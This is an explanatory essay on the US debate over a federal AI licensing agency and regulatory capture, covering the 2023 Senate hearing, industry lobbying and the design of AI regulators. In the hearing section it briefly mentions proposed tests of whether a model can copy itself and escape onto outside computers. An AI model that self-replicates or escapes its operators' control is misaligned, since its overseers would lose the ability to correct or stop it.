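# Regulatory capture and the US debate over an AI licensing agency

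## What did the labs ask for in 2023, and what is regulatory capture?

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a US Senate subcommittee for a new federal agency with the power to license the most capable AI models. Under licensing, a developer needs the government's permission before training or releasing certain models, and the government can later withdraw it. Critics soon replied that licensing would mainly protect OpenAI and a few other companies from competition. They called this regulatory capture, which means that a regulated industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests. The same charge appeared in newspapers again in the autumn of 2026.

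The dispute involves two separate questions: whether frontier models (those at or near the highest level of capability at a given time) should need a licence, and who should regulate them. Altman wanted a dedicated agency, meaning a new federal body whose main task is to regulate AI. The alternative is to rely on existing agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive conduct across most of the economy and could apply its current powers to AI.

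### The hearing of 16 May 2023

Altman's opening statement was tentative. According to the transcript, which the Senate Judiciary Committee published as *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he said that the government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements for models above a threshold of capabilities. He became firmer under questioning. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms they would make as king or queen for a day, and Altman named three:

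- A new agency would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away.
- Safety standards would set specific tests that a model must pass before release, for example whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers.
- Independent experts, separate from both the company and the agency, would audit whether the model met those standards.

Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Altman on where the threshold should lie. Altman said the easiest measure would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, though the figure would have to change as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred to define the threshold by what a model can do, and suggested two possible criteria: the ability to manipulate a person's beliefs or behaviour, and the ability to help create novel biological agents. Start-ups, researchers and open-source projects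 working below the threshold would face a different, lighter framework.

He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for the approach to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and not for what the models of 2023 could do. A licence that applies only to future models puts little burden on the market leader today, so it is easy for the leader to ask for one. But it also does little to keep out today's competitors.

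Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI with nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a licence, and asked whether an agency should be able to put a developer out of business. Altman agreed that it should. Kennedy then asked who would run such an agency and whether Altman would be qualified. "I love my current job," Altman replied, and offered to send recommendations of people who would be. The exchange was friendly, but a regulated company suggesting names for its own regulator is close to what people who worry about capture have in mind. Finding qualified people elsewhere is difficult because much of the expertise on frontier models is inside the companies that build them. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would still "run circles around them" if the agencies lacked money and scientists.

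Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, wanted a larger government role than Altman did. He granted that the FTC and other existing agencies could respond in some ways, but he thought the risks were too many, and the field too technical and fast-moving, for each agency to act on its own. He asked for a Cabinet-level organisation and took the Food and Drug Administration as a partial model. A developer would have to make a safety case to outside reviewers before releasing a product to 100 million people, and an agency would monitor the product afterwards and could recall it.

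Marcus, the witness who argued hardest for an agency, also brought up capture by name. When Senator Peter Welch asked what perils an agency would carry, Altman said that America might fall behind China and that rules might impose a burden OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not. Marcus agreed and added regulatory capture, which he described as a kind of greenwashing in which the government appears to act, nothing really happens, and the burden keeps out the little players. He treated capture as a hazard to plan for, and had already asked in his opening statement for independent scientists to examine models before release and hold the companies to account.

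The third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, disagreed with both men. IBM favoured what she called precision regulation, which would regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. The strictest rules would apply to the uses that posed the greatest risk to people, and companies would have to assess the effects of their systems and disclose how the systems perform. When Graham asked whether the country needed an agency, she said "I don't think so", because regulators already had authority in their own fields and waiting for a new body could delay action on present harms. But she also conceded to Graham that some tools might need a licence, agreed with Senator Chris Coons that the existing regulators lacked resources and legal powers, and told Senator Cory Booker that she could "absolutely" envision the need for a specialised monitoring body.

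Senator Josh Hawley doubted that a new agency would work. He said agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and he called this the history of the past hundred years. He proposed instead a federal right of action that would let anyone harmed by generative AI sue. Marcus did not want to rule out lawsuits, but he pointed out that litigation can last a decade or more and that existing law has gaps, for instance on misinformation at large scale. Hawley's objection would apply to any new regulator, so the evidence for it has to come from the record of other agencies.

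### Microsoft for, Google against

Nine days later, Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), a policy blueprint with a foreword by the company's president, Brad Smith, endorsed Altman's call and supported a new regulator to run the licensing regime. Its proposal was far more detailed than what Altman had said at the hearing. A developer would notify the regulator before a large training run, assess the model for dangerous capabilities, submit it to testing by internal and external experts, and monitor it after release. Microsoft proposed to start with a threshold based on computing power, which it called imperfect, and soon replace it with one based on capabilities.

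Microsoft wanted a second licence, for operators of the data centres where developers train and run these models. Operators would have to meet requirements on cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, and in some cases know who their customers were. The requirements would have bound Microsoft itself, which had built the supercomputer in Iowa on which OpenAI developed its GPT models, and every smaller cloud company that wanted the same business. Microsoft argued that licensed vendors would still compete for developers, and that a developer could run its own data centre if it met the standards.

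In the blueprint, Microsoft wrote that it and other leading developers would need to share their specialised knowledge to help governments define the threshold. Officials could hardly set a sensible threshold without that knowledge, but Microsoft was offering to help set the rule that decides which companies need a licence. Microsoft also had a financial interest in supporting Altman. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Calls for a New US Agency and Licensing for AI* (2023) put Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at $10 billion.

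Google opposed a new AI agency in June, in comments to the US Commerce Department. It asked for a "hub-and-spoke approach" in place of a "Department of AI", according to the passage quoted in Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI's calls for government A.I. czar* (2023). The hub would be a body like the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the spokes would be the regulators that already oversee particular sectors. Google argued that AI raises different issues in finance, health care and other regulated fields, and that the regulators there have the relevant expertise. The hub is the plan's weak point because, as the Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?* observed, NIST has no authority to enforce rules. The same article reported that Consumer Reports, a consumer group, also preferred an existing agency, the FTC.

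Microsoft and Google agreed on more than the headlines suggested. Both wanted existing laws and regulators to govern applications built with AI, and Microsoft quoted Google's advice on this with approval. They disagreed about the models themselves, including whether a government body should have to approve a powerful model before anyone uses it for a particular purpose.

Still, the split between OpenAI and Google is evidence against the crudest version of the capture charge, in which "Big Tech" as a bloc sought licensing to keep out competitors. If licensing simply benefited large AI companies, Google should have wanted it too, since it had its own frontier lab and could have afforded the compliance costs as easily as OpenAI. The split does not show that anyone's motives were pure, because a company that wants weak oversight has good reason to prefer several agencies with small budgets and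 few powers over AI. Self-interest can explain a preference for either arrangement, so a company's position alone is weak evidence for or against capture.

### What counts as capture

The modern theory of regulatory capture goes back to the economist George Stigler's 1971 article *The Theory of Economic Regulation*. Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and has it designed and run primarily for its own benefit, contrary to the view that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. In his account, regulation is something like a good that is bought and sold. The state can offer an industry subsidies, help with fixing prices, restrictions on substitute products and, above all, control over the entry of new rivals. Politicians supply these in return for votes and money. The industry tends to win because a rule can be worth a fortune to a few firms, which will organise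 to get it, while costing each of millions of consumers so little that they barely notice.

Altman's request caused alarm because a licence is the plainest form of control over entry to a market. Newcomers must obtain permission, and incumbents, the firms already established in the market, are usually better placed to get it. But Stigler's theory describes a tendency, so it gives a reason to be suspicious when an industry asks for licensing, and that suspicion then needs to be checked case by case.

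An industry can shape rules while legislators are writing them, so that the law favours incumbents from the start. The columnist Timothy Carney made this complaint about the AI companies in September 2026, in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026). He rejected the word "capture" because, he wrote, big business "has custody, as the father of the regulations". Alternatively, a legislature may pass a law to serve the public, but the agency that enforces it may come to favour the industry over the years. *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026), a column from the same month, describes companies that cannot repeal a law and so take control of its enforcers. Its first example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and never approved a new major carrier in 40 years. Stigler had used the same board as an example in 1971.

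Carney's distinction is useful even to someone who keeps the broader definition of capture, because the two problems have different remedies. Limits on hiring from industry can slow an agency's drift, but they don't fix a statute that lobbyists have already skewed in their favor. Careful drafting of the statute doesn't prevent the agency from drifting over the next 40 years.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and David Moss, a historian of economic policy, thought that people diagnosed regulatory capture far too freely. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), which they edited, they set a three-part standard of proof. Anyone who alleges capture must state what the public interest would require, in terms that others can dispute. They must show that policy moved away from that interest and towards what the industry wanted. And they must show that the industry deliberately pursued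 this shift, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused it.

Lobbying does not prove capture, since lobbyists often fail. Nor does the fact that incumbents profit from a rule, since the same rule may also benefit the public. For example, requiring companies to test new drugs before selling them keeps out small companies that cannot pay for trials, but it also keeps out drugs that do not work.

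By this standard, nobody could have proved capture in 2023. Industry action was easy to document, because Altman had made his request under oath. But there was no licensing law or agency, so there was no policy that could have shifted. The biggest obstacle was that the two sides disagreed about what was in the public interest. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, thought the labs were exaggerating the danger. If they were right, a licence would have burdened competitors for very little gain in safety, but if the danger is as serious as Altman told the senators, a strict licence may be what the public needs, even if OpenAI profits from it. Critics who warned of capture in 2023 were therefore predicting what a licensing agency would become and voicing a suspicion about why the labs wanted one.

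The forecast matters because it can divide people who agree about the risk. Someone may accept that frontier models are dangerous and still reject a licensing agency because a captured one would be worse than none. It would approve the incumbents' models, delay everyone else's, and reassure the public that somebody was in charge. The journalist Timothy Noah expressed a milder version of this worry in the subtitle of *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026), where he called President Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, then urged readers not to leave the solution to the frontier labs OpenAI and Anthropic. Others who share that fear of the technology prefer a flawed agency to none. As of December 2026, Congress has not created a dedicated agency to license frontier models. Ramzanali and Lenhart wrote that month in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying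 Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026) that the federal government is relying on laws Congress passed for other purposes and industries.

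## Did the frontier labs seek licensing to shut out competitors?

Some critics in 2023 accused the labs of exaggerating AI's dangers to win rules that would hurt their rivals. Others said only that licensing would hurt those rivals, whatever the labs intended. The evidence about licensing's effects is fairly good, but there is little evidence about the labs' motives. The labs' later lobbying also makes the simplest version of the accusation hard to believe, because OpenAI resisted several binding rules once legislators had drafted them.

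### The accusations of 2023

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen compared the calls for AI regulation to the campaign for Prohibition, which Baptists supported because they believed alcohol was ruining the country and bootleggers supported because a ban would make them rich. In a June 2023 essay and on a podcast the next month, he cast sincere campaigners for AI regulation as the Baptists and large companies as the bootleggers. Confino (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’*, quoted him saying that these companies wanted "a government-protected cartel" in which nobody could enter the business without "fleets of lawyers". Andreessen said they wanted protection from open-source models as well as from start-ups.

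Andreessen named no companies, and his firm declined to say whom he meant. He also had a lot to gain if his view prevailed. AI was core to many of the start-ups he invested in, as Fortune (2023) noted, and he sat on the board of Meta, which was releasing its models for others to download. His theory helps explain how a sincere cause can attract cynical supporters, but we can't use it to identify which chief executives are cynical, and the sincere supporters, his "Baptists", may be right about the danger anyway. Some supporters of licensing had no models to sell. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, a joint statement with the youth group Encode Justice, backed a tiered federal licensing regime.

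At a conference in September 2023, Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture firm Benchmark, described how Verizon and Comcast had used lobbyists to push bills through the Pennsylvania legislature that protected them from Tropos Networks, a wireless start-up Benchmark had backed. He thought the leading AI companies were doing something similar by spreading a negative message about open source, "precisely because they know it's their biggest threat". Mollman (2023), in *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI*, reported the speech and pointed out that venture capitalists might benefit if their start-ups could challenge the leaders more easily.

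Mollman's article also contains a remark that helps Gurley's case. In March 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said releasing very powerful models openly would be unwise, but he conceded that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He was talking about OpenAI's own secrecy, not about licensing anyone else, but the remark shows that commercial and safety reasons were already mixed in the company's thinking about openness.

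Altman had already answered part of Gurley's complaint when he promised the senators a lighter framework for start-ups and open-source projects, though they would still have to "comply with things". Six days after the hearing, Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. They added that the risks of existing systems seemed in line with those of other internet technologies.

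That should reassure a start-up building an ordinary product. It is a weaker answer to Gurley, because open-source models threaten OpenAI most when they get close to the frontier, and the licence would eventually have covered open models there. Altman expected few companies to compete at the frontier. When Senator Cory Booker asked whether this was dangerous, Altman saw both "benefits and danger", according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. One benefit was that the government would have fewer companies to watch. That would make supervision easier, but those few companies would also benefit from having less competition.

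Andrew Ng went further than Gurley on motive. In October 2023 he told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". In the same interview, which Business Insider quoted, he said lobbyists had used that fear as a weapon. He called licensing a "massively, colossally dumb idea", according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023). Ng had his own interests in the debate, since he led AI Fund, which builds and finances AI start-ups.

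The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat of extinction. His case is good evidence that companies did not invent the fear. But Andreessen's theory requires only that companies exploited the fear, which they could have done even if other people sincerely held it.

Ng's later submission to the Senate, *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, was more careful. He granted that some of the people warning about AI were sincere, but argued that large companies had an incentive to hype the danger and obtain rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. He also estimated the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a century at one in ten million, by multiplying a 0.1% chance that a leading system goes rogue, a 1% chance that other systems fail to stop it and a 1% chance that it gains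 the means to kill everyone. Ng called the calculation illustrative and its assumptions debatable. If the risk is that small, it is natural to look for a commercial explanation of why companies keep talking about it, but someone who thinks the risk is 5% doesn't need one.

On 29 October 2023, days before a British summit on AI safety, Yann LeCun wrote on X that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". Tangermann quoted the post in *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*. LeCun was replying to the physicist Max Tegmark, who had criticized him for dismissing the risk. According to the text that DailyAI reproduced, LeCun told Tegmark that Tegmark, Hinton and the researcher Yoshua Bengio were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open research. LeCun accepted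 rules for products such as driver assistance but opposed rules on research and development, especially "arbitrary limits on computation levels". This position also served the commercial interest of his employer, Meta, which had built its AI strategy around its open LLaMA models.

In an interview carried in NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*, Hassabis denied that DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture and said he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. He listed the harms that worried him, from misinformation and misuse to systems that people cannot control, and argued that governments should start acting before dangerous systems arrive. He defended regulation but didn't say how it would affect competitors. He could have defended himself better, at least on licensing, by pointing out that Google had opposed a dedicated agency. For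 that reason, LeCun's accusation fitted Altman much better than Hassabis.

Anthropic's position was in between. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023, Amodei emphasized testing and auditing rather than a licence. He wanted new models to pass safety tests, including tests by third parties and government experts, before the public could use them. If the government could keep a model off the market until it passed, this requirement would work much like a licence.

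In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2023) considered the effects of licensing. They argued that malicious developers would ignore the rule and that falling costs would soon make it impossible to enforce. They estimated that someone could train Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, for less than $1 million, so a licensing threshold would work for a few years at most. They also warned that only a handful of companies could lawfully build the best models, that thousands of applications would share the same security flaws, and that the licensed companies could dismiss outside critics as uninformed.

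A rule can be unenforceable and still crush competition if the people who obey it are not the people it is meant to stop. A university or a start-up with investors will not train a model illegally, but a criminal group or a foreign government might. However, the companies that could afford to train frontier models in 2023 were few, well known and dependent on large data centres, so licensing would have been easier to enforce for the models Altman wanted to cover than for models like Falcon.

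### Who would pay for a licence?

A fixed cost falls more heavily on a small firm than on a large one. Suppose a licence costs $20 million a year to get and keep. That is 0.2% of revenue for a firm earning $10 billion and 40% for a firm earning $50 million. The larger firm could easily absorb the cost, but the smaller one would probably have to leave the market or sell itself to a competitor.

An exemption for firms with less than $500 million in revenue means the smaller firm pays nothing at first. But when its revenue reaches $500 million, it owes the full $20 million, which is 4% of its revenue and twenty times the share that the $10 billion firm pays. Newcomers therefore face the full fee just as they start to become serious rivals. Delay can matter more than the fee, because a company with one model has nothing else to sell while it waits for approval.

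What the threshold measures also matters. Open-weight developers often give their models away, so they may earn little from a model that took as much computing power to train as OpenAI's. A revenue test would exempt such a developer, while a test based on computing power would cover it. Meta gave away its models too, but it earned billions from advertising, so a test based on the whole company's revenue would have covered it immediately. A revenue test could also exempt a well-funded laboratory that has no customers but can still build a dangerous model.

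A licence that the government can withdraw is also harder to apply to open-weight models. OpenAI can switch off a model on its own servers if it loses its licence, but Meta cannot recall a file that thousands of people have already downloaded. An agency that intended to enforce withdrawals would have good reason to be stricter with open-weight models before release. Licensing could therefore disadvantage open developers even if nobody at the agency or the labs intended it to.

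Ng rejected model size as a basis for regulation. He compared a large AI model to a powerful electric motor, which can go into a car or a weapon, and said that regulators should look at the car and the weapon. He preferred rules based on an application's reach, with stricter ones for a chatbot with 100 million users than for a research project with 100. In 2023, such rules would have put the heaviest burden on OpenAI and very little on its challengers. They would also have done nothing about the case Altman wanted licensing to cover, a dangerous model that has no users because it has not been released.

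### What the labs did when legislators drafted rules

OpenAI's record in Europe suggests that it did not mainly want regulation as a barrier against rivals, since a company with that aim should have welcomed strict rules. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to keep general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 out of the high-risk category of the EU's AI Act, which carries heavy obligations. OpenAI argued that the risk depended on how the system was used. This was closer to IBM's position at the May hearing than to Altman's.

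A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, was a clearer test of the labs' motives. It would have required safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train and let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm. The threshold exempted ordinary start-ups but covered Meta, so a lab seeking protection from open-weight competition might have welcomed the bill. OpenAI opposed it, saying that regulation of frontier models belonged with the federal government. Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic first asked legislators to narrow the bill, partly by dropping a proposed new state regulator. After they amended it, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

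The following year California passed a milder law, SB 53, which requires developers of frontier models to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. The law defines frontier models by computing power and places heavier duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI did not, and asked California to treat companies that met federal or European commitments as complying with state rules. Neither California bill required a licence, so a lab could consistently support licensing and oppose both bills. But OpenAI's failure to support either bill suggests that it did not want regulation for its own sake or as a barrier to competitors.

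Altman's tone in Washington changed as well. When he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he stressed that ill-considered rules should not slow American AI down (Fortune, 2025). A year later the White House prepared an executive order under which companies could voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government testing up to 90 days before release. OpenAI and Anthropic indicated support, but Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks, until recently Trump's AI adviser, persuaded the president to hold the order back (Fortune, 2026). Semafor noted that even this order would not have created a licensing regime.

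OpenAI could still have been acting out of self-interest. A company can call for regulation in general to gain goodwill and influence over policy, then fight the particular rules that would cost it money. This also steers policy towards the industry, and *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) treats corporate influence over AI rules as a much broader problem than entry barriers. But Ng and Gurley made a different accusation. They expected the labs to push for heavy rules, and OpenAI mostly pushed for light ones. Anthropic's record fits its public statements better. The original charge is more worth examining in its case, because it has supported binding rules and stood to gain from some of them.

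### The charge returns, 2025 to 2026

By late 2025 Anthropic had replaced OpenAI as the main target of these accusations. After the company reported a cyberattack that AI had carried out with little human oversight, Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation, and LeCun accused firms like Anthropic of using questionable studies to scare people into supporting rules that would shut out open models. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* also quoted Sacks's accusation that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". LeCun was reportedly about to leave Meta, so his employer's interest explains less of his criticism than it did in 2023.

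The accusation spread in July 2026, when Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body and the heads of the three leading labs all appeared to favour some form of outside checks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts for a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers did not. Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, made the argument against Amodei in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), comparing the situation to letting the makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generics. Miller worried about ten-person start-ups that cannot staff a compliance office, but companies that small are unlikely to train a frontier model. His comparison works better for a company such as Meta, or for a well-funded newcomer just behind the leaders.

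Amodei replied to his critics in a post on X in August. He said Anthropic had tried "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies down and give smaller competitors an advantage, and pointed to exemptions based on revenue or training costs in the rules it had supported. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks responded by comparing the proposed regulator to the office where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that models would wait in line for approval while China moved ahead. Sacks also wrote that Amodei thought frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", whereas he and his allies thought it "too powerful to centralize".

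Amodei agreed that AI tends to concentrate power, but he blamed the cost of computing rather than regulation. He thought open-weight models help only a little, because whoever has the most chips can still run them at the largest scale. Ma (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that he wanted rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks.

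The exemptions are a real answer to Miller, and the California record suggests that Amodei is sincere about them. But they help the competitors closest to Anthropic less. Kahn cited a report that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year. At that size, the $20 million licence in the example above would cost Anthropic about 0.03% of revenue, while a rival that had just crossed the $500 million threshold would pay 4%. Amodei's promise on open weights is also hard to assess until someone specifies what dealing with their risks requires.

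Opponents of regulation were lobbying too. In the week of 17 August, Zuckerberg spoke to Trump about a White House plan for a national AI regulator, but accounts of the call differ. Zhang (2026), in a Chinese-language report for Wallstreetcn, cited a senior White House official as saying that Zuckerberg clearly opposed the regulator. By another account, which also appears in The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), Trump placed the call, and Zuckerberg did not ask him to drop the plan but argued that the people appointed to the body should share Trump's light-touch approach.

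If that milder account is right, the head of a company was advising the president on what kind of people should regulate it. This is at least as close to textbook capture as Altman's 2023 offer to recommend people for the licensing agency. The advice also came from the company whose chief scientist had accused Altman of capture, and each side has tended to notice only the other's lobbying.

Chatbot subscribers took the complaint to court in September, suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported their allegation that the companies' leaders had, by publicly supporting slower AI development, made an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei still published more proposals on 30 November, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Some people who want stronger regulation than the labs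 do are also uneasy. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, welcomed Hassabis's plan as an improvement but agreed with another commentator that an industry-funded body was at greater risk of capture and could not replace government action.

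## Is a new AI agency easier to capture than existing agencies?

Hawley's complaint that agencies usually get captured applies to existing regulators too, so it is no reason to prefer the FTC to a new AI agency. Critics of a dedicated agency need the stronger claim that an agency that regulates one industry is easier to capture than one that regulates many.

### The case against a single-industry agency

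The legal scholar Jonathan Macey argued in *Organizational Design and Political Control of Administrative Agencies* (1992) that an agency regulating one industry is easier to capture than one regulating several. Legislators can influence an agency's decisions years later through the structure they give it at the start, including how many industries it regulates. A single-industry agency depends on its industry, because there is less reason to have the agency if the industry shrinks. It also hears few opposing interests, since the regulated firms follow everything it does and hardly anyone else does. An agency with many industries hears from rivals, because a favour to one industry often harms another.

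If five labs needed licences from a new AI agency, its officials would deal with the same five companies every week, and many could expect their next job offer to come from one of them. The FTC also deals with retailers, drug companies and data brokers, so its work would continue much as before if every AI lab closed.

The standard example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which from 1938 decided which airlines could fly between American states and what they could charge. A Senate subcommittee under Edward Kennedy reported in 1975 that the board had approved none of the 79 companies that applied to enter scheduled domestic service between 1950 and 1974. The lawyer Michael Levine had already found, in *Is Regulation Necessary?* (1965), that airlines charged much less for flights of similar length within California, where the board had no jurisdiction.

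However, the board had to decide whether "public convenience and necessity" required another airline, so established airlines could object that the market had no room for one. The licence Altman proposed would depend on whether a model was safe, so incumbents would have fewer grounds to object. The board's history also shows that capture can end. In the late 1970s its chairman, the economist Alfred Kahn, opened routes to competition over the objections of most large airlines, and in 1978 Congress passed a law that phased out the board's control over entry.

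Laws that cover the whole economy seem to have resisted capture better. The law professor Nicholas Bagley told a Senate committee that after Congress passed the Clean Water Act, the Occupational Safety and Health Act and similar statutes, it became much harder to argue that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit. This supports Macey, but it doesn't support leaving AI to existing agencies, because Congress can create a new agency without confining it to one industry. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which enforce those two laws, were new in the early 1970s.

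### Would expertise protect a dedicated agency?

The main argument for a dedicated agency is that it could hire people to test AI models, so it would not have to rely on what developers choose to show it. The FTC could also hire testers, but it would have to pay them from a budget that also covers the regulation of funeral homes and telemarketing.

Dickinson (2026) opposes new AI laws in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that technology-specific rules entrench incumbents, for much the same reason that Stigler gave. Dickinson would rather have courts apply general law on matters such as fraud and negligence. But the article also cites another scholar's view that existing agencies lack the authority, expertise and resources to regulate any emerging technology comprehensively, and gives this as one reason they turn to industry experts for guidance.

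A broad agency may also neglect an industry. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, makes this case in *An SEC CFTC Merger Would Not Save Money*. It opposes merging the regulator of commodity and derivatives markets into the much larger Securities and Exchange Commission, where those markets would be "just one concern of many". But it also says the industry has largely succeeded in keeping the smaller regulator short of money. So specialisation did not protect that agency from the companies it regulates.

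In-house expertise has limits too. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has employed specialists in aircraft safety for decades, yet it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had delegated most of the certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing. FAA engineers did not fully understand a flight-control system that could repeatedly push the aircraft's nose down, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A House committee found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA and that delegation had created conflicts of interest.

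The FAA, an existing agency, relied too heavily on Boeing when it certified the 737 MAX. But the FAA oversees nearly a single industry, as a new AI agency would, so the case does not support creating one over using the FTC. It is more useful as a warning about delegation. An AI agency that could not match the labs' salaries would be tempted to let the labs' staff run the safety tests, and it would then lose the independent knowledge it was created to have.

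Carrigan and Poole (2015) describe a similar trade-off in their review of how governments structure regulators. Making a regulator independent of politicians encourages its staff to develop deeper expertise and makes its policies more durable, but also raises concerns about accountability and capture.

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics thought the promotion weakened the regulation. In the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, Congress abolished the commission, gave safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and moved research and development to another body. An AI regulator inside the Commerce Department would face the same conflict, because the department exists partly to promote American business.

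But the split left the nuclear regulator with a single industry to oversee. In 2002 its inspector general found that it had allowed the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio to postpone a safety inspection, largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. After the postponement, workers discovered that acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's lid. Congress likewise removed promoting aviation from the FAA's mission in 1996, long before the agency certified the 737 MAX. Separating promotion from regulation is worth doing, but it doesn't stop a regulator from worrying about the finances of the companies it deals with every day.

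### Is AI one industry?

Macey's argument applies to AI only if the agency would hear from just one side. Banks that use chatbots and the developers that make them each want the other to be responsible for the chatbot's mistakes. An agency that regulated both would hear both arguments, along with those of cloud companies, chip makers and publishers. But the kind of licensing agency Altman described would cover only the few developers above its threshold. Banks and hospitals could still send it comments, but they would have no licence at stake.

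Although the AI labs compete with one another, they could all gain from an agency that keeps newcomers out, as the established airlines did when the Civil Aeronautics Board turned new applicants away. The companies hurt most by a strict entry rule often don't exist yet, so they can't hire lobbyists. But AI start-ups are better placed than would-be airlines were in 1950, because Meta and some rich venture capitalists are already arguing against entry barriers.

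*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors, but warns that many other special interests could try to sway a central AI regulator. A profession that fears replacement, for example, might press the agency to delay a useful model. Macey treats opposing interests as a protection against capture, but in this account they look like further sources of it. They protect the public only if the groups that organise happen to want something close to what the public needs, and nobody can know that before the agency exists.

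### What research on AI has found

Macey's argument is theoretical, and the cases from aviation, finance and nuclear power are analogies. Some data about AI exists, but none of the main studies compares a dedicated AI agency with existing agencies.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews that Wei conducted with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They looked at a list of ways companies influence policy and said which mattered most in AI.

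| Channel of influence | What it means | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which risks and remedies policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying through meetings, dinners and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers and think tanks, often through funding | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing them selectively | 9 |
| Status | Using the prestige of executives and engineers | 7 |
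| Media capture | Influencing coverage through sponsorship or relationships | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Giving money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Revolving door, personal networks, group identity, public relations, capture of private regulators | Five separate channels | 3 to 6 each |
| Information overload, procedural obstruction | Swamping officials with material, or delaying their work | 1 each |

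Companies can use agenda-setting and advocacy on Congress and the White House, so neither requires an agency. A dedicated agency would help most with information management, if it had the power to demand data and the staff to check it. But one former congressional staffer said that adding technical staff to congressional offices sometimes made those offices less likely to pursue the most extreme forms of regulation. This could be because experts spot bad ideas, or because they absorb the industry's view of what is reasonable.

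Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against their competitors, and one of them, an economist, said regulatory barriers were irrelevant "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". Most did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, but some expected the revolving door to get worse once there were rules to enforce. An executive at an advocacy group compared AI to the nuclear industry of the 1950s, because most credible experts had ties to the companies or would want to work for them after leaving government.

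These interviews cannot show how common or effective any channel is. Wei and colleagues picked interviewees partly for convenience and did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The numbers measure how often experts raised a channel, which may partly reflect what was in the news that winter. No US regulator was yet enforcing rules for general-purpose AI, so the experts could only predict how one would behave.

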